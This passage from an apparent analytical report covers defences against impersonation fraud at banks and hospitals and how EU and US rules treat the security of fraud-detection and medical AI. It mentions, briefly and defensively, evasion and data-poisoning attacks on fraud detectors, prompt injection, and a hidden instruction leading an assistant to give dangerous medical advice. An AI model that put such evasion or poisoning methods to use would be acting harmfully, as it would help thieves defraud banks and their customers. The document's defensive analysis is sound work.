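The fraudsters probably used an AI-generated voice, but the public evidence is thin. Reuters' sources said the callers used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. According to Il Post, Molesini knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised him. Zazoom's *Una telefonata dall'ad di Intesa* (2026), an extract from the newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano, also describes an AI-generated voice on WhatsApp, but its headline refers to a call from Intesa's chief executive, not the lawyer. Nobody seems to have published a recording or a forensic analysis, so the caller could have been a good human mimic.

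The same doubt applies to two other Italian bank frauds that came to light in September, one involving about €24 million and the other about €2 million. il Giornale reports that cloned voices were central to both, but BusinessOnline's *Dopo i presidenti di Banca Intesa e Fideuram, altra 2 banche truffate* (2026) notes that not every source mentions a cloned voice in each case. It does clearly describe an email in the larger fraud that appeared to come from a colleague. Prosecutors have not linked the three cases.

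Whether the voice was synthetic doesn't matter much for a bank deciding what to change, because the fraud also relied on forged documents and on deceiving a second executive, and a test for synthetic speech would have caught neither.

### What a fraud detector would have seen

Nobody has reported whether Fideuram ran its treasury transfers through a fraud detector. If it did, most of the inputs would have been genuine.

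| Input | What the bank's systems would probably have recorded | Was it misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| Person making the payment | The finance department, as usual | No |
| Device and network | The bank's own | No |
| Authority | A request from the chairman | No, he did ask |
| Amount | Large, but normal for an acquisition | No |
| Payee | A company the bank had perhaps never paid | No |
| Purpose | An acquisition | Yes |

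According to Il Post, nearly €100 million was an ordinary sum for such a deal and well within the means of a bank that manages €450 billion. The stated purpose was false, but the staff who entered it had been deceived into believing it, and adversarial training would not help a model detect that.

A detector might still have flagged eleven large payments to unfamiliar companies in three days. But if an analyst had asked the treasury or the chairman about them, either would have confirmed them. The money could therefore have left despite a correct alert, unless the analyst asked somebody the fraudsters hadn't reached.

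### The same trick at hospital help desks

In April 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services warned hospitals about callers who impersonated hospital employees to IT help desks. The caller typically claimed to work in finance and used a phone number with a local area code. They could give the employee's ID number and the last four digits of their Social Security number. They then said their phone was broken, so they couldn't receive login codes, and asked the help desk to register a new phone.

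Once the new phone was registered, the attackers could log in as the employee. They looked for logins to the websites where insurers manage payments to hospitals, then changed the hospital's bank details there so that the insurers' payments went to their own accounts. To the insurer, this looked like a hospital employee logging in with a valid password and code to make a routine change.

The department warned that attackers might use cloned voices, but the method doesn't depend on them, because a help-desk worker at a large hospital is unlikely to know what the employee being impersonated sounds like. The department gave no total for victims or losses, and there seems to be no later official count for hospitals. Outside healthcare, the US cleaning-products maker Clorox sued its help-desk contractor in 2025 for $380 million over a 2023 attack, alleging that the contractor's staff reset passwords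 for a caller without checking the caller's identity.

### Calling back on a known number

The cheapest defence is to end the conversation and ring the person on a number already on file. This works however good the impersonation is, because the real person answers. A call to Messina's usual number on 23 February would probably have ended the Fideuram fraud before it cost anything.

The advice was not new. Intesa Sanpaolo tells its customers to hang up on suspicious callers and contact the bank directly. On 6 February, 17 days before the fraud began, a press article on the website of Italy's banking association, ABI (2026), warned that AI could imitate people's voices and recommended checking through official channels.

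Fraudsters respond by giving the victim a reason not to call. Secrecy works especially well because it makes checking feel like a breach of trust. They may also supply a false confirmation, as they did when Molesini got confirmation by phone from a "lawyer" they had provided. Il Post recalls a similar case in Hong Kong in 2024, in which an employee was suspicious of a message about a secret transaction until he joined a video call with a deepfake of the finance chief. The company lost $25 million. Checking through a second channel therefore gives little protection if the fraudster chose the channel.

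The hospital callers had an excuse for avoiding this check, which was that their phone was broken. Sometimes that is true, so a hospital needs another way to verify employees, such as asking them to come in person or calling their manager on a known number to vouch for them. An attacker who can change the number on file beforehand, or take over the phone line, defeats the check completely.

The staff time needed for call-backs depends on how many payments a firm has to check. If a bank's treasury makes 40 payments a year of over €1 million to new payees, and each call-back takes 15 minutes, the checks take ten hours a year. A retail bank whose customers make a million payments a month to new payees would need 250,000 hours a month, so it can call back only about the riskiest ones. There seem to be no good public figures on how much fraud call-backs prevent, partly because a firm that stops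 a fraud with a phone call has little reason to report it.

### A second approver

Requiring two people to approve a payment protects against one person who is dishonest or mistaken. How well it works against deception depends on whether the two judge independently. If a fraudster can fool each of them 20% of the time, independently, 4% of attempts will fool both. But if the second person approves 80% of the fraudulent requests that the first has accepted, 16% will.

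At Fideuram, the second approver worked under the first, and the fraudsters had messaged him separately, so his agreement added very little protection. A better second approver would be someone outside the chain of command, such as a risk officer, who has to obtain the evidence personally rather than from the person making the request. The fraudsters might deceive that person too, but they would first have to find out who it was, which is harder if the bank rotates the job.

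Requiring a second approver makes honest staff wait, which is a particular problem when a genuine deal has a deadline. An approver who sees hundreds of ordinary requests and no frauds will also tend to stop reading them. It makes sense to require a second approver only for payments that are both large and unusual. Again, it is hard to find measurements of the effect on this kind of fraud.

### Delaying payments to new payees

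A delay gives people time to talk to each other, which the Fideuram fraudsters tried hard to prevent. The delay also matters because stolen money moves on quickly. Everything sent to Hong Kong on the last day came back, but about three-quarters of the money sent to the Portuguese companies over the first two days did not.

A 48-hour hold on new payees would have kept the first €4.98 million in the bank until 25 February, when the alarm was raised. But if Banco BPI raised that alarm, it was because the money had arrived. With a hold in place, BPI would have had no transfer to flag, and the fraudsters would have had two more days to keep Molesini convinced. A hold therefore needs to include a check, such as a call-back by someone who wasn't involved in the request.

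Fraudsters can get around a hold on payments to new payees by having the victim make a small payment first. A bank can counter this by holding the first large payment to a payee instead of the first payment of any size. Holds hurt honest customers most when the payment is urgent.

The closest thing to a measure of what a routine delay would save comes from an FBI team that asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers. The team reported stopping about two-thirds of the money in the cases it handled in 2024, or roughly $560 million. Victims had reported these cases early enough for a freeze to be worth trying, so the figure shows that speed matters but not how much money a routine delay would save.

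### Checking the payee's name

In a payee check, the bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account and warns of any mismatch. This helps when a fraudster pretends an account belongs to someone the victim already pays. It could help with the hospital fraud, because an insurer that expects to pay St Mary's Hospital would learn that the new account belongs to somebody else.

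Checking the payee's name against the account would probably not have stopped the Fideuram fraud, because the payment instructions named companies that apparently did hold the accounts. A name match doesn't show whether the company is owed the money.

The large UK banks introduced the check in 2020, and it has the best figures of any control here. According to the trade body UK Finance, losses to invoice and mandate scams, in which a fraudster substitutes their own bank details for a real payee's, fell from about £114 million in 2019 to £69 million in 2020 and £50 million in 2023. The check seems to have reduced these scams, which it was designed to prevent, although the pandemic and other bank measures could explain some of the fall. Total losses from scams that trick customers into sending money were about £451 million in 2024, almost the same as the roughly £456 million lost in 2019, after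 reaching £583 million in 2021.

Fraudsters adapt by registering a company with a similar name, or by telling the victim in advance to ignore the warning. Warnings are easy to ignore because many are false. They can appear when a customer types "Bob" for an account held by "Robert", or when a business trades under a different name from the one on its account.

### Limiting what one call can change

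A payment limit reduces the loss when the other controls fail to detect a deception. The same reasoning supports giving a voice agent few powers. If Fideuram had capped payments to new payees at €5 million a day, with no exception for the chairman, the fraudsters could have taken at most €15 million in the three days. The first transfer was only €20,000 below €5 million. That may be a coincidence, or the fraudsters may have known of a limit at that level or guessed at one.

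An attacker can split the money into smaller payments if the cap applies to each payment rather than to the day's total. They can also wait, but every extra day gives the real Messina another chance to speak to Molesini. The drawback for the bank is that a genuine acquisition would need an exception, which fraudsters will also request. The person requesting an exception should therefore not be able to approve it.

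At a hospital help desk, the most dangerous combination of requests in a single call is a new password and a new phone for login codes, because together they give the caller full control of the account. The help desk could handle one of these by phone and require an in-person visit for the other. It could also send notice of any change to the old phone and email address. Insurers could keep paying into the old bank account for a few days after someone changes the details.

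A strict rule could lock a doctor out of patient records during a night shift. The hospital can avoid this by giving a caller temporary access to the clinical systems they need, but not to payroll or insurers' websites. An impostor could still read patients' records until the access expired, which would be a serious breach of privacy, but couldn't redirect the hospital's income.

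## What financial, health and AI rules require

Most of the defences described so far are voluntary. As of late 2026, none of the main EU or US rules explicitly requires a bank, insurer or hospital to attack its own models before relying on them. Several binding rules require security tests of the computer systems around the models, and a firm could include attacks on the models in those tests. The EU's AI Act mentions poisoning and evasion, but the duty covering them starts in December 2027 and doesn't apply to most fraud detectors.

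### The AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets security requirements only for "high-risk" systems. This legal category covers listed uses, such as credit scoring, and some regulated products, such as many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must withstand outsiders' attempts to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and inputs designed to make the model fail.

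The article does not set a particular test or pass mark, but a company would struggle to show that it had prevented evasion if it had never tried to evade its own system.

Article 15 also covers the weakness exploited in the Milan poisoning experiment, in which a bank's model learned from fraud it had missed. If a high-risk system keeps learning, companies must design it to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial causes of error from natural ones, such as a change in the population. The difference matters for testing because a detector that handles changes in its customers well may still fail against a deliberate attack.

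These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The law's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender could therefore keep an old credit model outside the Act by not redesigning it, even if a redesign would make it harder to attack.

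### The exception for fraud detection

The high-risk list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The exception mainly matters to lenders, since a detector that only scores payments doesn't assess creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of software that looks for forged identity documents and income statements. Fraud detection must be the system's main purpose, but the lender may also use the output in its credit assessment.

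A lender will therefore have to protect the model it uses to assess whether an applicant can repay, but not the one it uses to check whether the applicant's payslip is genuine. Attackers seem at least as likely to target the second model.

According to *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, a model that assesses risk or sets prices in life and health insurance is high-risk even if it also looks for fraud, because there is no fraud exception for such models. A system that only manages claims is outside the category.

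The rules are stricter for public benefits. The European Commission treats software that flags possible fraud in applications for sickness benefits as high-risk, because a flag can delay or stop someone's payment. It does not treat software that assesses only companies' claims for reimbursement as high-risk, so the software a public insurer uses to check a clinic's bills would probably be exempt from the high-risk requirements.

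The Act's list also excludes biometric systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as ordinary voice identification, but it includes emergency patient triage.

The guidelines on these boundaries are still a draft and won't be binding, although Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, expects national authorities to follow them. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company.

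### Security tests that may miss the model

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required EU banks, insurers and payment companies to test their systems since January 2025. All but the smallest must test the systems that support their critical or important functions at least once a year. The methods include vulnerability scans, code reviews and penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. Firms selected by supervisors must also undergo a more demanding test, normally every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems.

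DORA doesn't mention evasion or poisoning. A bank could pass a penetration test by showing that nobody can break into the server that runs its fraud detector, but the thief in the 2020 experiment didn't need to break in. The exercise held every three years is a better opportunity to test for these attacks because it starts from the methods criminals might use against that bank. The testers could take over a test account and try to move money without the detector flagging it.

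### US guidance on bank models

From 2011, US banks relied on the SR 11-7 guidance to manage the risk that a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that independent experts challenge each important model and that banks compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes. The suggested tests include running the model on data from a later period, but none involves deliberately trying to fool it.

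Banks also don't have to follow the guidance. The regulators state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. Separate security standards require banks to test their key controls regularly, but they don't mention attacks on models either.

The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it applies to a payment-fraud detector but not to an assistant like bunq's. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the three regulators, says a request for information on how banks use AI will follow. Until that leads to guidance, banks have to work out the risks of agents for themselves, as an opinion piece in American Banker complains.

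A detailed validation plan can have the same gap. Uddin (2026), in *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking*, proposes scoring a fraud detector on performance, stability over time, fairness and the quality of reports to the authorities. Each is scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and the overall score is the lowest of the four. A detector with an overall score of 1 is supposedly ready for a regulator's examination.

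None of the scores involves an attack, so a detector could get full marks even if a thief could use a surrogate model to evade it and empty accounts. Uddin acknowledges that the validation stage omits adversarial testing and suggests adding gradient-based and poisoning attacks later.

The framework also shows how hard it is to keep up with the rules. It dates from May 2026 but is based on SR 11-7, which was withdrawn that April. It describes fraud detection as high-risk under the AI Act, although the Act makes an exception for it.

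FS-ISAC's voluntary framework for the financial industry has nearly the opposite gap. It covers poisoning and prompt injection at length and matches threats to controls, such as filtering prompts and having a person check outputs. But it concentrates on generative AI and covers evasion attacks in only about a page near the end. It also leaves each firm to decide how much risk to accept. A US bank that used both documents would have a method for validating its fraud detector and a list of attacks on its chatbot, but little advice on testing the detector against attacks.

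### Rules on voices and impersonation

The New York Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity regulation requires the banks and insurers it licenses, with some exceptions, to carry out a penetration test every year and use multi-factor authentication for anyone who accesses their information systems. In an October 2024 letter on how the regulation applies to AI, the department added no new duties but recommended that firms avoid voice, video and text messages as proof of identity and use something a deepfake can't imitate, such as a physical security key.

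NIST's digital identity guidelines, revised in 2025, accept a biometric only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone, so a voice alone never qualifies. The guidelines also allow at most one false match in 10,000, but this limit applies to impostors who don't try to sound like the customer. The verifier in the Mandarin cloning experiment was set to that same rate and still accepted many of the clones. Federal agencies must follow the guidelines, but private banks don't have to.

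The Monetary Authority of Singapore advises financial firms to run a penetration test at least once a year on any system that customers can reach over the internet. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk that, unlike the new US guidance, cover generative AI and agents. Its guidelines are not law, but it considers how well a firm follows them when judging the firm's risks.

### Hospitals and medical software

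Most US health providers and health insurers must follow the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. They must assess the risks to electronic patient information and periodically re-evaluate their safeguards. In January 2025 the US health department proposed requiring penetration tests every year and vulnerability scans every six months, but these requirements are not binding unless the department finalises them.

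The rule protects patient information, so it is clearly relevant if a hidden instruction could make an assistant send out or alter a record. It is less useful if the assistant tells a pregnant patient to take thalidomide without accessing or changing any records.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Since March 2023, makers seeking approval for a device that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses. They must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 lists poisoning and evasion among the threats to AI devices, but such guidance is not binding.

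The law's definition of a medical device excludes software for a hospital's administrative work, such as billing and booking appointments. A system that detects fraudulent claims is therefore not a device, but a classifier that examines moles is. A chatbot could be either, depending on what its maker intends it to do. Utah's prescription pilots also operate under agreements with the state. The FDA's security duties fall on the maker, so a hospital that buys a device has to ask the maker which attacks it tested the device against.

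The table applies these rules to some of the models in the earlier cases.

| Model | Binding duty in the EU | Binding duty in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Payment-fraud detector | General security tests | General security tests |
| Credit-scoring model | The same, plus measures against poisoning and evasion from December 2027 | General security tests |
| Private insurer's claims detector | General security tests | Depends on the state; yearly penetration test in New York |
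| Bank's voice identification | General security tests | General security tests |
| Medical image classifier | Measures against poisoning and evasion from August 2028, if it needs outside assessment | Security plan and processes, if it can connect to the internet |
| Hospital's appointment line | General data-security duties | Risk assessment under HIPAA |

### Who pays for a scam

A bank that has to refund fraud victims has a financial reason to test its fraud detector, whatever the rules on models require. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most consumers who are tricked into sending money by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Banks can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

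Suppose a bank is deciding whether to check a payment of amount *a*, which has a probability *p* of being fraudulent. The check costs *c*, and the bank would bear a share *s* of any loss. Looking only at its own costs, and assuming that the check always works, the bank should check the payment if

p > c / (s × a)

If checking a £1,000 payment costs £10, a bank that bears the whole loss from fraud should check when the chance of fraud is above 1%. A bank that bears half the loss should check when the chance is above 2%. If the customer bears the whole loss, checking doesn't reduce the bank's fraud losses, though it may protect its reputation.

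Splitting the cost also gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that collect stolen money. It can see patterns that the sending bank can't, such as 20 strangers paying the same new customer in one afternoon.

US law limits what consumers lose if someone else makes an electronic transfer without their permission, but generally doesn't require a refund if the customer was tricked into making the transfer. A US bank therefore has a stronger financial reason to stop criminals from using a cloned voice to take over an account than to stop them from using it to deceive the customer. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 to make banks refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank, which is the kind of deception Blue41 demonstrated with bunq's assistant.

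In Singapore, a bank must pay for a customer's losses from certain phishing scams if it failed in specified duties, such as sending transaction alerts or monitoring for fraud in real time. If the bank and the telecoms company both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. Banks therefore have a strong reason to meet the listed duties but less reason to go beyond them, for example by testing whether a patient thief could get past their fraud detector.

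Refunds also give dishonest customers a reason to file false fraud reports, which can poison the detector. None of these schemes would have protected Fideuram, because the bank itself was the victim.

### Reasons that help an attacker

Customers who are wrongly refused need to know enough to challenge the decision. US lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. In the EU, people subject to certain fully automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about how the system made the decision. The EU's top court ruled in February 2025 that this means an understandable explanation of how the system used the person's data. It also ruled that an authority or court can weigh this right against trade secrets. A bank doesn't have to publish its model or threshold.

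The level of detail in an explanation matters. In an example from Uddin, a detector flags a payment of $842 because it is 5.2 times the account's recent average of $162, comes from an unfamiliar device and is one of seven payments in 24 hours. An honest customer would find this explanation helpful, but a thief would also learn from it to spend less and more slowly, and would have some idea of how much less to spend.

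But Uddin wrote those reasons for use in suspicious activity reports, which US banks send to the authorities and are not allowed to reveal to the customer. A bank can therefore give the precise reasons to investigators and tell the customer only that the payment was unusual for the account and came from a new device.

Some reasons are also safer to disclose than others. Telling a thief that an account is too new helps them little because they can't make it older. A detector that relies more on features the attacker can't control, an approach the FRAUD-RLA results supported, would be harder to evade and safer to explain. When the reasons are riskier to disclose, a bank can offer a review by a person who has access to all of them.

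### Approving a model that keeps changing

A new fraud model normally needs testing and approval before use, and attacks continue in the meantime. Uddin allows three months for independent validation of a new detector. Once the detector is running, retraining becomes mandatory only after its performance has stayed below the limit for two consecutive months. The entire poisoning attack in the Milan experiment lasted no longer than those two months.

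Federal Reserve guidance lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before validation is complete if it takes precautions, such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also excludes simple fixed rules from its definition of a model. A bank under attack could therefore cap payments to new payees the same day and spend longer on the retrained detector.

A bank could get its procedure for routine retraining approved once instead of seeking approval for each new version. The FDA already allows something similar for medical devices, whose makers can submit a plan describing future changes and how they will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. A bank's plan could require each retrained detector to catch a fixed set of known frauds, stay below a limit on false positives and resist a standard set of attacks.

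An attacker who poisons the training data could still exploit this if each version only had to perform about as well as the one before. A detector that lost 1% of its recall every week would pass each comparison but lose about 23% in six months. The bank should also compare each new version with one from several months earlier and keep an old version ready to restore.

### Blocking fraud without blocking customers

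Liability rules that encourage banks to stop fraud also encourage them to hold legitimate payments. UK banks can delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to investigate.

A better detector reduces this conflict. Uddin compared models on 118,108 online payments, assuming that each fraud caught saved about $152 and each false alarm cost $25. Logistic regression caught 2,521 frauds but also flagged 16,096 legitimate payments, for a net loss of about $19,000. XGBoost caught 3,360 frauds with only 1,021 false alarms, for a net gain of about $485,000.

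Making a good detector harder to attack can bring back some of the false alarms, as the Milan defence did. If a defence raised XGBoost's false alarms by half, the bank would spend about $12,800 investigating the extra 510 or so, at $25 each, and the defence would have to stop 84 more frauds to pay for itself. If each false alarm also cost the customer $25 in time and trouble, the defence would have to stop 168 more frauds to cover both costs.

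An average can also hide differences in how customers are affected. Uddin's fairness test checks whether the detector relies on different features for different ethnic groups, not whether it wrongly flags one group more often. A supervisor could ask a bank for three figures before and after it adopts a defence: the fraud it misses under attack, the honest payments it holds, and how those held payments are spread among its customers.
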